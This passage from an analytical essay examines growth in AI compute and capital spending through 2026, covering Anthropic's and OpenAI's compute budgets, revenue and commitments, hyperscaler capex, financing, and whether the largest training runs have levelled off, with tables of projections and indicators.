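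OpenAI could therefore have paid for a $1 billion run in 2024 with a fifth of its R&D compute budget. Denain and Wu estimate that it instead spent about a tenth of the budget on final runs for all the models it released, and that GPT-4.5 accounted for roughly 80% of that spending. The following year, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, and that learning to scale this up further would have taken time it didn't have in a competitive market.

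Cotra based her $1 billion forecast on what companies could budget and would be willing to risk. On that basis she was too cautious, since OpenAI was spending several times that much on R&D compute a year before her forecast date. Her forecast for the final training run was still too high, because developers found better uses for most of the money. Correcting only the total budget would have raised the forecast path and increased the error in training spending.

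## Has spending growth begun to slow?

Total spending had not slowed by late 2026. Developers' compute budgets were growing three- to fourfold a year, and the large cloud companies had just set another record for capital spending. Spending on the largest training runs may have levelled off, but developers could easily have afforded larger ones.

### Developers' compute budgets

Anthropic's compute bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 amounts to almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing by a factor of four a year, compared with a factor of three for OpenAI.

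These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they could grow just because more people use the products. But Anthropic's research spending has also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent more on R&D compute in those six months than in all of 2025. These figures imply growth of at least ×2.8 a year, and more than ×4 if all the other compute spending went to R&D.

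OpenAI's compute spending rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to a reported $16 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Spending therefore grew about 2.3-fold in 2025 and would grow about threefold in 2026.

OpenAI's data center plans do point to a slowdown. The company had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, capacity would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year over those two years. Outside forecasts put OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so most of the slowdown would come in 2027, when capacity would grow by a factor of about 2.2. OpenAI's spending projection shows a slowdown slightly later, around 2028.

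Some of the growth in spending also reflects higher prices. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI thinks this price may include a large premium. A forecaster who multiplies Anthropic's ×4 spending growth by the long-run improvement in price-performance would therefore overestimate how fast its computing power is growing.

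### Capital spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has grown about 70% a year since then.

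The four companies have not yet given figures for their 2027 spending, only phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more." Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely, which would be growth of only ×1.37. At ×1.7, they would spend about $1.24 trillion.

The research firm TrendForce also expects slower growth. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports its forecast that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60%. But TrendForce had earlier forecast 50% growth for 2027, and the four American companies' guidance for 2026 started at about $640 billion in January. Estimates that implied a slowdown have so far tended to rise as the year they covered approached.

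Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that all AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of world output. That was above the 1% of US GDP that Carey and Cotra used as a ceiling, and several times the share that the Apollo program took. But their ceilings applied to a single training run or project, and data centers, unlike Apollo, last for years and earn money from customers. Still, the spending shows that private investors can put more than 1% of US GDP into AI without a government megaproject.

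The next table shows how long each growth rate could last before spending reached a given share of the economy. It assumes a US GDP of $32 trillion in 2026, growing 3% a year, and uses this formula:

years left = ln(target share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(yearly growth ÷ 1.03)

| Measure | Starting amount | Share of US GDP | Growth a year | Years to 1% | Years to 3% | Years to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
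| Anthropic's compute spending | $40 billion (annual pace, third quarter of 2026) | 0.13% | ×4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | $50 billion (2026) | 0.16% | ×3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Four cloud companies' capital spending | $730 billion (2026) | 2.3% | ×1.7 | Passed | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| All AI capital spending | $1 trillion (2026) | 3.1% | ×1.7 | Passed | Passed | 0.9 |
| Largest known training run | $490 million (mid-2025) | 0.002% | ×3.5 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

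None of the growth rates for total spending could last much beyond 2029 without pushing spending above 5% of US GDP. If the limit were 10%, the cloud companies' rate could last 1.4 years longer and Anthropic's six months longer. Only the rate in the training-run row could last into the 2030s, because that spending starts from such a small amount.

The developers and the cloud companies also can't grow at different rates indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. Within five years they use about 80% of the total. This leaves more time than the earlier estimates of 2027 or 2028, which covered the five best-equipped developers and compared growth in spending. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have run out of other companies' chips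 to rent, they could keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if capital spending more than doubled every year. It considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

A shortage of cash may slow the cloud companies sooner. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, and for Amazon, Google and Meta it was negative in the third quarter. The rating agency S&P expects six large companies, including these four, to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). The companies are among the richest in the world and can borrow, but lenders will now have more influence over how fast they expand.

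### Can developers pay for what they have ordered?

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Rubio-Licht 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). That was more than the $16.3 billion in revenue from the first half of the year (Dina 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says*).

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% over the previous quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before. The earlier rate is equivalent to ×35 a year and was unlikely to last. But 47% a quarter is still ×4.7 a year, faster than Anthropic's compute spending has been growing.

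Anthropic's compute spending fell from about 150% of revenue in 2025 to less than 60% in the third quarter of 2026. The company still had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit in the second, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, according to Fortune.

OpenAI is growing too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, after tripling in 2024 and more than quadrupling in 2025. So far, customers' payments show no sign of a shift to growth at the pace of the economy.

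Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns today. Its November filing listed about $895 billion in commitments, which an amendment a week later raised to $900.9 billion. They are mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) breaks them down by date:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
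| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| After 2030 | $449 billion | |

The first row is almost 80% above the third quarter's annualized compute spending, so Anthropic's signed contracts will keep its spending growing quickly for about another year. They don't guarantee growth of ×4, which would take spending to about $100 billion over those twelve months. After that, the existing commitments grow by only about ×1.3 a year, which keeps spending from falling but does little to keep it growing fast, though Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts. If spending continued to grow at ×4 a year, it would total $900 billion by early 2029.

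The same contracts would become dangerous if Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, though the company can afford a large slowdown. Anthropic warned investors that much of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use and haven't made long-term commitments. Its own obligations are much harder to cut. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, it would total $68 billion over the next year, less than the $70.7 billion due. To keep a compute bill averaging $117 billion a year below 60% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, or three times the current pace. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach that level in the spring of 2028.

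Lenders accepted some of this risk before revenue rose sharply. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $50 billion expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annual revenue rate was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion in debt to buy Google's AI chips. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, agreed to absorb part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the backed debt but demanded 8.5% on the unbacked $4.5 billion. Google provides similar support for about $15 billion of data center loans.

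Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on developers' growth. That seems right for the near term, but only 13% of the chip loan depended solely on Anthropic and the chips. The rest shows that investors trust Broadcom. Whether lenders would fund a company like Anthropic at ten times this scale depends partly on how much more risk its suppliers are willing to take, and Google had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion in the third quarter.

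If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale, and another developer might use the chips at a lower price. A financial crisis could therefore reduce spending quickly but have a much smaller effect on the computing power available for training.

### Training runs may have levelled off

Final training runs appear to cost far less than these budgets. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates have typically been too high. At the prices used in the earlier estimates for Grok 4 and rented Nvidia chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $100 million to $220 million. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every one or two days in the third quarter.

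According to a post in backslashN's thread, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the low figure includes training after the main run, so leaving out reinforcement learning doesn't explain it. Vladimir Nesov, who noted in the thread that the largest models may have used more, guesses that Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable line, used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, that run was smaller than Grok 4's a year earlier. He expects the run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. He previously expected 6 × 10^27, though for faster, less precise arithmetic.

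At the same prices, a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion. If it finished in mid-2027, the cost of the largest known run would have grown ×1.7 to ×2.6 a year since Grok 4. This would be slower than the ×3.5 trend but still much faster than the economy grows. The estimate covers only one company's plan and relies on a guess about it. OpenAI and Google may have trained larger models without publishing the figures.

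Cotra's and Davidson's models could not produce this pattern because both assumed that a larger budget meant a larger training run. If R&D still accounts for over half of Anthropic's compute spending, the company now spends more than $20 billion a year on R&D compute, and even a $1 billion training run would use less than 5% of that.

If training spending were flat, the usual multiplication would give effective compute growth of about ×4.5 a year instead of ×16, which would suggest that the slow phase had already started. But METR's time horizons lengthened faster in 2026 than before. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

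Better algorithms require experiments, and much of the money seems to be going to them. R&D compute is therefore a better input for a forecast than the cost of the largest training run. The model by Whitfill and colleagues uses R&D compute, but it assumes that training and experiments keep fixed shares of the budget, which no longer looks safe.

If Epoch AI's trends continued from Grok 4, a training run at the start of 2030 would use about 7 × 10^29 FLOP and cost about $140 billion. That is more than Anthropic has committed to spend for all purposes in an average year from late 2027 to 2030. If no run costs more than Grok 4 before the end of 2026, the cost of the largest run would have to grow ×6.5 a year to return to the trend by 2030. A forecast that depends on a run of that size needs a reason why developers would go back to putting most of their new money into single runs.

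### A switch or a pause?

Growth in AI spending has slowed before without falling to the pace of the economy. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then grew by about 70% a year. A forecaster in 2024 could easily have mistaken that slowdown for the shift to growth at the economy's pace.

New hardware can also cause a lull in spending. If a much better chip is about to arrive, developers have a reason to postpone their largest runs, and cloud companies may have to wait for deliveries. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion because of late deliveries from other companies. The four cloud companies' guidance for the year implies spending of $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third, when it grew 22%. One flat quarter would be very weak evidence about the trend.

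Several measures together could distinguish a lack of money from a wait for hardware:

| What to watch | If money or demand has run out | If developers are waiting for chips | In 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest training run | No new record for years | No new record until the new chips are in use | No known record since Grok 4 |
| Quarterly capital spending | Stays flat | Stays flat, then jumps | Up 22% in the third quarter |
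| Rental price of existing chips | Falls while chips stand idle | Stays high until the new chips arrive | Up about 30% early in the year |
| New long-term contracts | Dry up, or lenders demand much higher rates | Continue, for later delivery | Still growing |
| Developers' revenue | Grows more slowly than their compute bills for several quarters | Keeps growing, if existing chips can meet demand | Growing at least as fast |

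The first two rows can't distinguish between the explanations for a year or more, and a deliberate pause in training would look the same in the first row. Rental prices are more useful, but they also fall when new chips make old ones less attractive, so idle chips are the stronger sign. In 2026, supply was falling short of demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the world's capacity to serve AI models was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold.

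A real switch to slower growth would probably show up in new contracts before it showed up in spending. Anthropic's payments will rise until at least September 2027 under its existing commitments, even if it signs no new ones. If investors lost confidence tomorrow, the company's total compute spending could keep rising for a year, and a forecaster who watched only that total would date the switch to 2028.
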